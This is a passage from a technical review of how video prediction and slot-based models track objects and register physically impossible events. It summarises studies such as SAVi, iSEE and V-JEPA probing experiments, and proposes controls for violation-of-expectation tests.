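Slot attention works on single images, so if it runs separately on each frame of a video, the slot that holds a ball in one frame may hold a cone in the next. On rendered videos of moving shapes, this method scored only 7.3% on a version of the index that requires each object to stay in the same slot throughout.

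Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video*, raised this to 92.8% with a network called SAVi. Instead of starting from random slots in every frame, SAVi passes them on:

corrected slots(*t*) = slot attention(patches of frame *t*, predicted slots(*t*))

predicted slots(*t* + 1) = predictor(corrected slots(*t*))

The predictor estimates how each slot will change and can take the other slots into account, for example when two objects are about to collide. Slot attention then corrects the estimate using the next frame. A slot that already describes the ball and roughly where it will be can more easily match the ball's patches. SAVi learned from six-frame stretches of video, each half a second long, but it also worked on 24-frame clips.

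The method broke down on scenes with scanned household objects in front of photographed backgrounds. The slots settled on fixed regions of the picture, such as stripes, regardless of what moved through them. Kipf and colleagues got SAVi to work again by training it to produce optical flow, a map of how each point in the picture moves, instead of the picture itself, and by giving each slot a hint about its object in the first frame. A single point at the object's centre was enough of a hint for SAVi to score 78.3%. Performance suffered little when the points were off by about a fifth of an object's size, but it fell sharply without any hints. SAVi therefore needs much less help than PLATO, but it discovers objects unaided only in simple scenes.

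### What happens to a hidden object's slot

Even with hints, SAVi has trouble with occlusion. Kipf and colleagues show a crowded scene in which the model loses some objects and swaps the identities of others. In *iSEE*, Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure, which slot models share, to the averaging step.

Suppose a ball covers two patches, and its slot has a weight of 0.9 on each. The averaging step divides by the total of 1.8, so each patch supplies half of the update. A screen then slides in front of the ball. The two patches now show the screen, which matches the slot poorly, so their weights drop to 0.02 each. Dividing by the new total of 0.04 still gives each patch half of the update, which is as strong as before but now describes the screen. The average doesn't contain any information about how poor the match was, so the learned network that combines it with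 the slot's old content cannot take that into account. Over the next few frames, the slot comes to represent the screen or another object, and when the ball reappears, a different slot may represent it.

Paudel and colleagues measured how well models keep track of hidden objects in LA-CATER, a set of rendered videos in which geometric objects hide one another and a cone may cover a target object and carry it away. SlotContrast, a slot model from 2025, trains each slot to stay similar to itself from one frame to the next, but the target returned to its old slot after only 32% of occlusions.

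### Letting the slot wait

One remedy is to update a slot from the network's own predictions when the image contains no information that could correct them. Loci-Looped, a model that Manuel Traub and colleagues published in 2024, encodes an object's position and appearance separately and has a gate for incoming visual information. While the gate is closed, the model predicts where the object goes. It also needs an image of the empty background.

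iSEE, from October 2026, does not need a background picture or any labels. It tracks how strongly each slot matches the patches of the current frame, and divides this by the highest value the slot has reached so far. If the best match around the object's last position falls below a threshold, iSEE pauses the slot. When the slot matches something well again, anywhere in the frame, iSEE resumes updating it. The threshold for resuming is higher than the one for pausing, so a glimpse of only part of the object does not end the pause.

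Only the appearance stays fixed during the pause. A component called the walker keeps updating the position by following whatever now stands where the object disappeared. If a cone covers a ball and then slides left, the walker shifts the ball's position left too. After each occlusion, the training program compares the walker's path with the place where the paused slot found its object again, and adjusts the walker to bring the two closer.

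Paudel and colleagues scored each model by the share of hidden frames in which a box around the predicted position overlapped sufficiently with the hidden target, averaged over several degrees of overlap. These are the results with a fixed camera, in per cent:

| Model | Extra information | Behind an object | Inside a cone | Carried by a cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM, a supervised tracker | boxes, identities, visibility | 73.8 | 86.7 | 81.0 |
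| iSEE | none | 80.5 | 84.2 | 78.7 |
| iSEE with the position frozen | none | 57.8 | 56.8 | 41.9 |
| Loci-Looped | background picture | 56.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| SlotContrast | none | 8.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

Loci-Looped did far better than SlotContrast, but no better than predicting that the object stays where it was last seen. A competing team produced Loci-Looped's scores, and a team that knew the model better might have got better results with it.

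iSEE returned the target to its old slot after 86% of occlusions, and still did so after 78% of those that lasted more than about four seconds. Most of this gain came from the pause. When Paudel and colleagues added only the pause to SlotContrast, the rate of return rose from 32% to 78%, but its score for locating hidden targets went only from 7% to 20%. The complete iSEE scored 81%, and the last addition, the walker, accounted for 51 points of that. Keeping an object's identity and knowing where it has gone are evidently separate problems.

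iSEE did less well with a moving camera, where its location scores were between 46% and 54%. On filmed street traffic, it returned a hidden car to its slot after 48% of occlusions, against 29% for SlotContrast. It can also confuse a hidden object with one that looks alike, and it cannot follow an object that had no proper slot before it disappeared.

Paudel and colleagues describe iSEE as learning object permanence without labels. The walker learns where hidden objects go, but they wrote the rule that a slot with no visual support should keep its content, which amounts to assuming that the object still exists. That assumption is also always correct in the test videos, because the targets never cease to exist. A violation-of-expectation test would include videos in which the cone lifts and the ball is gone, and would check whether the model's prediction error rises.

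### Slot quality and planning

Separate slots might also be useful for acting. A world model predicts how a scene will change if a robot makes a certain movement, and a planner uses these predictions to choose movements that lead to a goal. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, tested whether cleaner slots lead to better plans. In their main task, PushT, a round agent has to push a T-shaped block into a given position in a flat simulated scene. The planner tries 300 sequences of movements in the world model, keeps the 30 that bring the predicted slots closest to those of the goal, generates new sequences from these, and repeats the process.

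Researchers saved SlotContrast at different points in its training and trained a world model on each version, keeping everything else the same. The better the slots separated the objects, the more often the planner succeeded, with a correlation of 0.96, though the gains levelled off once the slots were good. In a second task, with a robot arm and a cube, the gains levelled off early, partly because the measure of slot quality mostly reflects the large arm, but the plan's success depends on the small cube.

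A correlation across versions of one network does not isolate the effect of separating objects, because later versions may also encode each object more accurately. The planner also reached most of its goals without clean separation. It reached 75% with VideoSAUR, an older slot model that scatters objects over several slots and mixes them with the background, against 85% with SlotContrast. VideoSAUR caught up when Nazirjonov and colleagues gave the model the agent's own position and trained it to predict hidden slots from the others, neither of which SlotContrast needed.

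The researchers also compared the slot model with DINO-WM, which plans with patch representations from a similar pretrained image network, without slots. When they changed colours and other features of the scene, the slot model was the most robust on PushT, but DINO-WM was nearly as robust. On the robot task the two were about equal. LeWM, which learned its representation from scratch and represents each frame as a single list of numbers, did much worse in several of these conditions. Much of the robustness therefore seems to come from the pretrained image networks that the slot model and DINO-WM use, which a comparison with LeWM alone would not have shown.

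### Whether object codes are necessary

The case for built-in object structure rests on comparisons like PLATO's, in which a model with object codes succeeds and a similar one without them fails. These comparisons show that object codes help when training is limited, but not that they are necessary, because a different network without them, or the same one trained on more video, might also succeed.

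V-JEPA has no object slots and never receives object masks, yet it got 98% of the IntPhys pairs right. Cosmos, which also has no slots, got 85%. At least for simple rendered scenes, a model does not need separate object codes to tell possible from impossible events.

Results on solidity give some support for representing objects separately. V-JEPA showed no reliable gain on solidity, whereas ADEPT passed the rotating-screen test and PLATO passed tests of solidity after training on far less video. But the models took different tests, ADEPT's physics engine has solidity built in, and PLATO is given masks that show exactly where each object ends. A fair comparison would need a slot model and a patch model of equal size, trained on the same unlabelled video and scored on the same test pairs.

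Object codes are not sufficient either. SlotContrast has a slot for each object and still loses most of the objects that go out of sight. A rule for what to do when an object stops being visible fixed this, and a network without slots could learn something similar. For example, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found in *Tracking Is Not Permanence* that V-JEPA 2's predictions for a hidden region stop favouring a moving ball within about 0.3 seconds, even though the network gets 84% of the IntPhys pairs right. Without adding slots, they then trained its predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box and the box later opens. Before this training, the prediction for the opened box resembled a scene with the ball in about 5% of cases, and afterwards in all of them.

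A network without slots may also represent objects in a less obvious way. Aw and colleagues, for example, could extract outlines of whole objects from BabyZWM, although nothing in the network's design separates objects. Success without slots is therefore evidence that object representations do not have to be built in, though a network may still need to have them. The success of ADEPT and PLATO makes an early notion of objects a more plausible explanation of infants' expectations, because it would let infants learn from little experience. It does not show that infants are born with this notion, which would be just as useful if they acquired it in their first few weeks.

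## Checking that the surprise comes from the violation

Bordes and colleagues argue that if two videos are identical except for an event that breaks physics, researchers can attribute any difference in surprise to that event. But the event also changes visible features such as the amount of movement, and a network could react to those alone. In 2026, three research groups tested such explanations, mainly on V-JEPA networks, and each found cases in which the surprise did not track the violation.

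### Scoring only where and when the violation shows

To measure how often the background, rather than the violation, determines the result for a pair, Xu and Cai compared the ordinary surprise score with one restricted to the place and time of the violation. As a precedent, they cite a 2016 study by Yeung and two colleagues, which found that infants' looking at particular regions of a display could reveal a reaction that their total looking time did not show.

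Xu and Cai find the earliest frame at which the relevant object looks different in the two videos. From that frame on, they mark the pixels that the object covers in only one of the videos. If a ball has vanished from the impossible video, for example, the marked region is the area that the ball still covers in the possible one. The local score is the impossible video's prediction error minus the possible video's, averaged over the patches that overlap this region. The global score is the same difference averaged over all predicted patches.

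They trained a V-JEPA network of their own on BabyView's head-camera recordings and tested it on Physical Concepts, the set that Piloto and colleagues made for PLATO. After 10,000 of its 83,250 training steps, the 150 pairs divided as follows:

| | Local score right | Local score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Global score right** | 47 | 19 |
| **Global score wrong** | 24 | 60 |

The two scores disagree on 24 + 19 = 43 pairs, or 28.7%. The global score is right on 47 + 19 = 66 pairs (44.0%) and the local score on 47 + 24 = 71 (47.3%). For 150 pairs, the margin of error around 50% is about eight points, so neither score is evidence that the network distinguishes possible events from impossible ones. The 47 pairs that both scores get right aren't evidence of this either, because both are wrong on 60 others.

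When a network performs at chance, the disagreement between local and global scores mostly shows how easily the background can change whether a pair is scored as correct. In the pair that the network got right by 0.0007, the local difference was 0.0318 in the wrong direction, more than forty times as large. In another pair, the local difference was 0.0691 in the right direction, but errors elsewhere brought the global score down to −0.0169.

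The 28.7% also comes from a stage of training when the scores disagreed unusually often. They agreed on about 89% of pairs before training, 59% at step 12,000 and 89% again at the end. The scores agree as often in an untrained network as in the fully trained one, so agreement alone is not evidence of an expectation. At the end of training, accuracy was still near 50% on Physical Concepts and in the mid-50s on IntPhys. Xu and Cai report that the local differences grew during training and describe this as rising confidence. However, they calculated this only from pairs that both scores got right, and the differences on the other pairs may have grown too.

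Local scoring is more informative for networks that beat chance globally. On continuity, the V-JEPA network that Su and colleagues trained on SAYCam scored about 80% globally but only 54% locally, so most of its apparent success came from outside the violation. The original large V-JEPA rose from about 68% to 73%. The large V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 both kept fairly high accuracy on unchangeableness when scored locally. On directional inertia, all four networks stayed below 50% on either score. If the 150 pairs are spread evenly over the five concepts, each of these percentages is based on only 30 pairs, which means the large V-JEPA gained one or two pairs on continuity and the SAYCam network lost about eight.

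Scoring only the region where the violation occurs rules out the background as an explanation, but not the region's content. If the ball is missing from the impossible video, the local score compares patches of ball with patches of empty floor, and a moving ball may be harder to predict regardless of what the network expects. Xu and Cai show an IntPhys pair in which three of the four networks made larger errors on the possible video, in the same region where the impossible video contained the violation. They suspect this happened because objects moved there only in the possible video, but they have not tested it.

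### Flipping and reversing the videos

In the conference abstract *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) also consider motion the most likely rival explanation. Objects in natural video move only a short distance between frames. A network could therefore react to an object that jumps across the picture because such motion was rare in the video it was trained on, even if it doesn't represent objects at all.

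To separate the two, Hu and colleagues changed the physics of videos from GRASP and IntPhys while keeping the motion statistics the same. They used three transformations:

- A left-right flip turns the video into its mirror image. No everyday physical law distinguishes left from right, so a possible event stays possible and a network that has learned physics should not react.
- An up-down flip makes dropped objects fall upwards at their usual speed. Events that involve gravity become implausible.
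- Time reversal leaves every frame as it was and plays them backwards. A ball that was slowing down now speeds up by itself, which violates expectations about momentum.

If V-JEPA's surprise depended only on how much things move, none of these changes should affect it. On GRASP, V-JEPA showed surprise at the up-down flips and the reversals but not at the mirror images, as it should if it has learned about gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, it showed surprise only at the mirror images.

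The GRASP result is evidence that V-JEPA has learned something about the direction in which events normally run. The reversed videos are better evidence of this than the upside-down ones, because reversing a video leaves each frame unchanged. An upside-down scene also looks odd for reasons unrelated to gravity, such as having the floor at the top, and the mirror images do not control for this.

V-JEPA's lack of reaction to reversed IntPhys videos may be less of a problem than it seems. Reversing a video makes it implausible only if gravity or momentum plays a part in it. In the simplest IntPhys scenes, a screen rises in front of stationary objects and then comes down, which looks much the same backwards. V-JEPA's reaction to the mirror images is more of a problem, because it suggests that the model's error on IntPhys depends partly on the layout of the scene or the direction of movement,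 neither of which affects plausibility.

Even so, this does not explain how V-JEPA got 98% of the IntPhys pairs right, because both videos in a pair have the same layout. The transformations test expectations about gravity and momentum, and an object that disappears behind a screen violates neither. The abstract also gives no effect sizes. Hu and colleagues are extending the test to other models and comparing the results with people's judgements.

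### The same movement over a platform and over a gap

Another way to separate movement from physics is to find a movement that is possible in one setting and impossible in another. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, a preprint by Anton Hristov, Aleksandar Slavov and Vasil Vasilev, does this with a falling sphere. The sphere falls toward a small platform that is either solid or split by a gap. It then either stops at the height of that platform or continues to a second, lower one.

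| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Solid platform** | possible | impossible |
| **Gap** | impossible | possible |

The researchers rendered 256 versions with different sphere sizes, positions, colours and camera angles. They gave V-JEPA 2 the first second of each video, which ends just before the sphere reaches the platform, and had it predict the next three. For a given setting, the two videos are identical up to that point, so the network makes the same prediction for both, and any difference in error must come from what happens next.

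V-JEPA 2's error was higher when the sphere stopped than when it passed through, both over the gap and on the solid platform. Stopping is impossible over the gap but possible on the platform, so the impossible video's error was on average 0.0069 higher than the possible video's over the gap and 0.0067 lower on the platform. Both differences were well outside the margin of error. If the model expected the platform to stop the sphere and the gap to let it through, its error would have been higher for the impossible video in both settings.

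The effects of movement and impossibility can be separated by the kind of subtraction that Bogartz and colleagues used for the rotating screen. Let *T* be the extra error for stopping rather than falling, and *V* the extra error for an impossible event. The impossible video's error minus the possible video's is then

- over the gap: *T* + *V* = 0.0069
- on the solid platform: *V* − *T* = −0.0067

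This gives *T* = 0.0068 and *V* = 0.0001, so almost all of the difference comes from the type of movement, not from impossibility. When the researchers shifted the colours of the entire clip, *T* was 0.0077 and *V* was −0.0002. The calculation assumes that *T* is the same in both settings, which may not be quite true, because the shadows differ and the platform hides the sphere differently.

The experiment does not establish why stopping was harder to predict. The sphere falls throughout the first second, and the network may simply have continued that motion regardless of what lay below.

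A tester who had used only the gap would have concluded that V-JEPA 2 expects unsupported objects to fall. The high score for support on GRASP could have a similar cause if the impossible videos in that test contain movement that is harder to predict. This cannot explain V-JEPA's score on IntPhys, because the sets of four videos cancel out any reaction to the ending alone. The failure on the solid platform also agrees with Garrido and colleagues' earlier finding that V-JEPA showed no reliable gain on solidity.

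### One threshold for both settings

To test how well prediction error works without a matched video, the researchers chose a threshold using 24 other versions of the scene and applied it unchanged to the 256. They classified any video whose error reached the threshold as impossible.

| Setting | Possible videos flagged | Impossible videos missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% |
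| Solid platform | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% |
| Both | 69.0% | 23.2% | 53.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on possible and impossible videos. On the solid platform, the threshold wrongly flagged every video in which the sphere came to rest as it should. Flagging low errors instead of high ones would improve accuracy there but reduce it for the gap. The combined balanced accuracy of 53.9% is reliably above chance, with an interval from 52.1% to 55.8%, but a system with this threshold would wrongly flag more than two-thirds of ordinary events.

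### Still frames and shifted colours

If a large prediction error indicated a physically surprising event, the error should be small for a clip in which nothing happens. Hristov and colleagues tested this with a smaller version of V-JEPA 2 on 192 videos from Physion++, a set of simulated scenes with collisions, dominoes and water. They cut each video into 16-frame clips and compared each clip with still versions made by repeating its first, middle or last frame 16 times.

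On average, the still versions had the higher error. In a typical video, about 84% of the original stretches had an error no higher than the average of their still versions. In an earlier pilot on ten videos, stretches with more motion tended to have larger errors (a correlation of 0.60), but six of the videos also had a high-error stretch in which almost nothing moved.

The still clips do not isolate the effect of motion, because repeating a frame also changes what the network has seen before. Perfectly frozen clips are probably rare in the training videos too, so unfamiliarity may have added to the error. In this version of the test, the encoder also processes all 16 frames before the predictor receives its share, so some information about the later frames can reach the predictor, and the score does not measure forecasting alone.

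The colour control changes how a scene looks without changing what happens in it. Shifting the hue of a whole clip lowered the average error by about 0.003, and darkening the clip lowered it by nearly as much. Changing only the last four frames, which the network had to predict, had no clear effect on average. If a colour shift affects both videos in a matched pair equally, it need not change the result of comparing them. It matters when a tester compares a video's error with a fixed threshold or with the error for a video of another scene.

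### Teleportation and sudden changes of colour

*LeWorldModel* includes a colour control in its violation test. Its network predicts the representation of the next frame from the preceding frames and an agent's action. The test used three simulated environments: a dot that moves between two rooms, the PushT task, and a robot arm that picks up a cube. Each recording had an undisturbed version, a version in which an object suddenly changed colour, and a version in which one or more objects jumped to random positions.

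In LeWorldModel's network, the jump raised surprise significantly in all three environments, while the colour change raised it less, and not significantly. Two other networks reacted to both changes in the first two environments and to neither consistently in the third. Without the colour change as a control, all three networks would have seemed to detect violations of continuity in the first two environments. The control showed that only LeWorldModel's network reacted specifically to the jump.

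The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a sudden change of colour is not purely visual, because it also violates the expectation that objects keep their features. Young infants miss colour changes that happen out of view, so a model of them might be accurate if it did not respond to such changes, but a model of adults would not be. Second, the changes were not equally large. In PushT, for example, both the agent and the block jumped, but only the block changed colour.

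Hristov and colleagues tested the same network on 256 new PushT episodes. In one condition, they gave the network the opposite of the action that had produced the next frame. In the other, they recoloured the frame it had to predict, changing the picture by about as much as the action had. The wrong action raised the prediction error, so the network does use information about actions. But the new colours raised the error more, except when the changes were smallest.

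The choice of colour also mattered. PushT shows the agent in blue and the block in grey. In 233 of 256 episodes, the error was higher when the researchers painted the block blue in the frame to be predicted than when they painted it an equally different orange. This reaction is not necessarily a fault, because blue normally marks the agent and so may carry useful information. A wrong action is also a milder disturbance than teleportation, and the two sets of results do not contradict each other. But they show that the network's insensitivity to colour in the original test does not hold for colour changes in general.

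### What a poor error score leaves open

These studies cover few networks, most of them versions of V-JEPA, and almost all the scenes are simulated. The platform experiment varies one kind of event, with a handful of colours and camera positions. No one has run the same experiment with an object behind a screen, so we don't know whether V-JEPA 2's reaction to a disappearance would depend as much on the type of movement.

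A network may contain physical information even if its prediction error does not track whether events are physically possible. Hristov and colleagues trained simple probes to tell possible from impossible videos in IntPhys 2. Probes on V-JEPA 2's representations were right about 57.9% of the time, and probes on simple statistics of colour and frame-to-frame change were right 50.0% of the time. These figures include recoloured and darkened copies of the videos. On the original videos alone, the accuracies were 54.8% and 51.8%, and the difference was no longer reliable. The probes identified which copy they had been given 97.7% of the time, so appearance was much easier to read from the network than plausibility.

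More powerful probes can detect more violations. Punzo and colleagues trained probes on pairs from InfLevel, GRASP and IntPhys, and their best probe for V-JEPA classified both videos correctly in 95% of new pairs. V-JEPA scored far lower on GRASP and InfLevel-lab when measured by prediction error. Probes have the advantage of labelled examples, but the gap still means that we can't safely infer from a low prediction-error score that a network's internal states carry no information about the violation. Prediction error combines everything the network failed to predict, so much larger contributions from movement and colour can hide a small one from physics. For the same reason, a probe can sometimes read a hidden object from a network's internal states even when the network's prediction error does not change as the object disappears.

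### Controls for a new test

The crossed design of the platform experiment is the most valuable of these controls, because it can detect a preference for any type of movement, including types that the tester has not thought of. The others need only the videos a tester already has:

- Make each movement possible in one setting and impossible in another, and report the settings separately. The impossible video should have the higher error in both, since an average over the two can hide opposite results.
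- Mark where and when each violation is visible before computing any scores, then report local and global accuracy together. If accuracy falls to chance when the score is restricted to the violation, the success came from somewhere else.
- Mirror both videos in each pair, and in a separate run shift their colours. Verdicts that were right should stay right. Reversal is useful only for events that look wrong backwards.
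- Compare ordinary clips with still ones. If the still clips have the larger errors, the size of the error does not indicate how much happened.
- Put an untrained network of the same design through the whole procedure. For example, *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports 57.8% on GRASP for a network trained partly on physical time series, 2.2 points more than a control trained on video alone, and interprets the gain as greater sensitivity to physical anomalies. Untrained networks in Garrido and colleagues' tests scored nearly as high on several of the same properties, so this result needs its own untrained baseline before it counts as evidence of an expectation.
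- If the system will have to judge single videos, choose the threshold on one group of scenes and apply it to others. Report false alarms and misses for each type of event, because a threshold that works over a gap may fail completely on solid ground.

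## Checking whether a system keeps track of a hidden object

A network could pass all of these controls, with its error rising exactly where and when a ball should have reappeared, without representing the ball while it is hidden. The score depends only on what happens after the screen has come down. By then, the network's input may still include frames from before the ball was hidden, and the network can compare them with the new ones, like the program that stores the first frame of an IntPhys video.

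Xie and Alanwar tested V-JEPA 2 on filmed magic tricks and found that its prediction error tracked the amount of movement rather than the moments people had rated as surprising. V-JEPA 2 might have had no expectation about the hidden coin or card, or the overall error might have been too coarse a measure to detect one. They therefore designed a test that examines the network's prediction for the hidden region, moment by moment.

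### Comparing a prediction with two worlds

In the main version of the test, a ball moves at a steady speed along a straight row, while up to four rectangles drift about elsewhere in the picture. At a chosen frame, the video splits into two worlds. In one the ball carries on, and in the other it vanishes. The test then has four steps:

1. Xie and Alanwar remove the patches along the ball's path from that frame onwards. The encoder receives the rest of the video, which is identical in both worlds.
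2. The predictor computes representations for the missing patches.
3. The encoder processes each complete world, which gives one reference representation of the region with the ball and one without it.
4. If the prediction is closer to the reference with the ball, the decision for that moment is "present". Otherwise it is "absent".

They repeat this for 60 scenes with balls of different sizes and report the share of "present" decisions every 0.27 seconds. Movement and background can't bias the decisions toward one world, because the network makes a single prediction and everything outside the ball's path is the same in both worlds.

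A network with no memory would probably fill the gap with background, which would be counted as "absent", so it would not necessarily score 50%. To find the right baseline, Xie and Alanwar remove the same patches from scenes that never contained a ball. They also calculate the score a network would get by copying the last patches it saw. For balls that go into a box, they add an exit control, in which the ball leaves the picture just as the box closes. This distinguishes expecting the ball to be in the box from expecting there to be a ball somewhere.

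### How long the ball stays in the prediction

V-JEPA 2 comes in three sizes, called ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g from smallest to largest. These are the shares of "present" decisions, in per cent, by the time since the ball was last visible:

| Ball | Network | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 1.60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | ViT-L | 58 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Moving | ViT-H | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
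| Moving | ViT-g | 98 | 17 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Never shown, moving version | ViT-H | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stationary | ViT-L | 95 | 25 | 23 | 12 | 18 |
| Stationary | ViT-H | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 | 35 |
| Stationary | ViT-g | 100 | 12 | 27 | 3 | 25 |
| Never shown, stationary version | ViT-H | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

For a moving ball, ViT-H's share drops from 92% to 0% in a single step. The network partly retains a stationary ball, with an average share of 41% from 0.53 seconds onwards, but copying the last visible patches would have given about 97%.

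The "present" or "absent" decisions overstate how completely the ball is lost. Xie and Alanwar also placed each prediction on a scale from 0 (the world without the ball) to 1 (the world with it). For a moving ball after 0.53 seconds, ViT-H's prediction was at 0.43, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball and 0.87 for a copy of the last view. A prediction at 0.43 counts as "absent" because it is just below halfway, but it still contains a clear trace of the ball. The trace faded slowly, to 0.33 after almost three seconds.

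A moving ball may also disappear from the prediction because the network expects it to still exist but is unsure where it is. V-JEPA 2 learned by minimising absolute error, which rewards predicting the median of the possible outcomes. If the network gave the ball a 30% chance of being in each of three places, the best prediction for all three would be empty background. Uncertainty about position cannot explain the results for the stationary ball, whose position is known. With the stationary ball, the larger ViT-g did worse than ViT-H.

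### Changing what else is visible

V-JEPA 2 was trained to fill in blocks that were hidden for the whole clip and covered about 90% of the picture. The test instead hides a narrow band, starting partway through the clip, and leaves almost everything else visible. Xie and Alanwar therefore ran a version closer to training, in which a block is hidden for the whole clip and the ball rolls into it after being visible for 2.1 seconds. One step after the ball entered the block, the shares were 8% for ViT-L, 52% for ViT-H and 33% for ViT-g, and none exceeded 30% at later steps.

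When a random 90% of the surroundings was also hidden, ViT-H kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds, with shares between 87% and 100%. The share for scenes without a ball was 70% at first and then no more than 2%. The other two model sizes still lost track of the ball immediately. ViT-H can therefore use earlier views of the ball to predict a hidden region, but it does so only when little other information is available.

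Xie and Alanwar suggest that the network normally fills a gap from the patches around it at the same instant. In another experiment, they made the ball visible again in the last four frames. A network that connected the two ends of the ball's path should have placed the ball in the gap. The result changed only at the step next to the reappearance, from 0% to 15%. They treat their explanation as a hypothesis, partly because the same kind of mask did not prevent other networks from learning to continue a hidden movement.

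### Information that the predictor barely uses

The encoder retains much more than the predictor's output suggests. In another set of scenes, a visible box closes over the ball and moves away with it. For the 3.5 seconds after the box closed, a simple classifier could tell from the encoder's representation of the box whether there was a ball inside, with 91–100% accuracy. The encoder processes all the frames in its window together, so its representation of the box's patches can include information from frames in which the ball was still visible. That information would be lost once those frames had left the window.

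Yet when the box opened after half a second, ViT-H's prediction resembled the world with the ball in only 5% of scenes, and after two seconds in none. The encoder had been tested with a trained classifier and the predictor with a plain comparison of distances. To check that this did not explain the difference in results, Xie and Alanwar tested the predictor's output with classifiers trained to detect the ball in the encoder's representations. These found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later. However, new classifiers trained on the predictor's output could distinguish scenes with a ball in the box from both controls 99–100% of the time. The output therefore does depend on the ball, but not in the form that the encoder uses to represent a ball that is present.

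The exit control was useful for testing Cosmos, the generator that predicts compressed codes. After a ball had spent about a second in a moving box, Cosmos gave its reappearance a higher probability than when the box had never held a ball, by 20.1 units on a logarithmic scale. But compared with scenes in which the ball had left the picture, the difference was −2.7, with a margin of error that included zero. Cosmos therefore predicted a ball somewhere in the scene, not specifically in the box. When the box stayed still, the advantage over the exit control was 20.7, so Cosmos could keep track of a hidden object for at least a second, but not when its container moved.

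### Why a higher IntPhys score is not enough

The brief training on scenes with boxes, which taught the predictor to expect the ball when a box opened, also raised ViT-H's IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%. To test whether the score rose because the network had learned object permanence, Xie and Alanwar trained other copies of the predictor on similar scenes without the special practice at predicting the inside of an opened box. In one version the objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in a third every object jumped to a random position in every frame.

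| Training | IntPhys, two context frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise | Moving ball "present" at 1.07 s | Ball in a closed box "present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% | 0–5% |
| Opening boxes | 93.3% | 91.4% | – | 100% |
| Normal movement | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% | at most 30% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% | at most 30% |
| Random jumps | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% | at most 30% |

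The network trained on normal movement scored as well on IntPhys as the one trained on boxes, but it did not learn to expect a ball to stay in a box. Even training on random jumps, which teaches a network that objects do not stay anywhere, improved the score by 4.5 points. That part of the gain probably comes from the network getting used to rendered scenes. The ranking of the last two rows depends on how the tester calculates surprise. If the tester keeps the lowest value over several context lengths, the network trained on random jumps does slightly better than the one trained on motionless scenes.

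Conversely, a network can do well at detecting a hidden coin but poorly on IntPhys. Xie and Alanwar trained another network on videos of real hands closing over a digitally inserted coin. After an early version of this training, the network expected a coin in any hand that had held one, even if the coin had been taken out before the hand closed. Once the training included such cases, the network distinguished hands with a coin from hands without one in most of the 12 new events, but its IntPhys score fell to about 27% in one run and 31% in another, well below chance.

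Passing the hidden-region test may not show that a network keeps track of a hidden object. The network trained on random jumps kept a stationary hidden ball in at least 88% of scenes, although nothing in its training scenes stayed still except the background. It may have learned to copy what it last saw in scenes that look like these. The network trained on boxes also continued to predict the ball for up to 1.6 seconds in most scenes after Xie and Alanwar showed it, in the last frames, that the ball was gone. An expectation that later evidence cannot change is closer to a fixed habit than to keeping track of an object. The success with boxes carried over to natural backgrounds (85–97%), but no one has tested it on real footage of objects going into containers.

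### What a successful probe proves

If a probe can accurately read a fact from a network's internal states on new videos, this shows that those states contain information about the fact. How much we can conclude from this about hidden objects depends on what the probe has to read and which frames it receives. Esmati and colleagues, for example, used linear probes to read from the internal states of video generators whether a clip was possible. Each probe received an average over the whole clip, including the frames after the object should have reappeared. The probes' high accuracy therefore does not establish that the generators represented the object while it was out of sight.

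*Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (Yin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to predict something closer to the location of an unseen object. The videos show real rooms filmed by a moving camera. An object appears and then leaves the view as the camera turns away. The probe receives the network's representation of the video so far and a description of the object, taken from frames in which it was visible. It then predicts the object's direction from the final camera position. Random guessing would be wrong by 90 degrees on average. Of the ten networks, Fast3R, which reconstructs scenes in three dimensions, had the smallest error, at 33 degrees, though it may have had an advantage because some of the test rooms were in its training data. VideoMAE followed with 36 degrees and V-JEPA 2 with 45.

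Yin and colleagues tested whether the probes used the earlier frames by giving the networks only the last frame and keeping everything else the same. The error rose by about 10 degrees for V-JEPA 2 and for the generator Wan, but by only 2 degrees for VideoMAE, a rise that could have been chance. VideoMAE's good score is therefore not evidence that it remembered the object. Its probe may have relied on the layout of the room, since a view of the kitchen counter helps predict where the sink is. The test also includes no cases in which the object has gone, so a network could do well by remembering where objects were, without any expectation about whether they stay there.

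Even if a probe recovers information that the network really holds in memory, it does not show whether the network uses that information. Researchers can investigate this by changing the network's internal states and checking whether its output changes.

Esmati and colleagues added noise to one stage of a generator at a time while it produced a video. They fed the video back into the generator and used their probes to judge how plausible it was. In Wan, the probes read plausibility best at stage 22 of 30, but adding noise to stages 3 to 5 did the most damage. So the stage where a probe works best need not be the one that most affects the video. Noise in an early stage can spoil a video in many ways, so the experiment does not isolate physical information. The videos were also judged by a probe rather than by people.

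Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, tried a more targeted change. Alam trained a probe to tell possible from impossible IntPhys videos at each layer of VideoMAE. The best one, at layer 5, was right about 70% of the time, and the one at the first layer did almost as well. A linear probe multiplies the representation *h* by a list of weights *w* and adds a constant *b*. Alam shifted the representation by *α* steps in the direction of the weights, towards "impossible":

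new score = *w* · (*h* + *α* *w*/‖*w*‖) + *b* = old score + *α*‖*w*‖

The probe classified every test video as impossible with a shift of 5 steps, and as possible with a shift of 5 steps in the other direction. Alam concludes that physical reasoning in VideoMAE can be steered.

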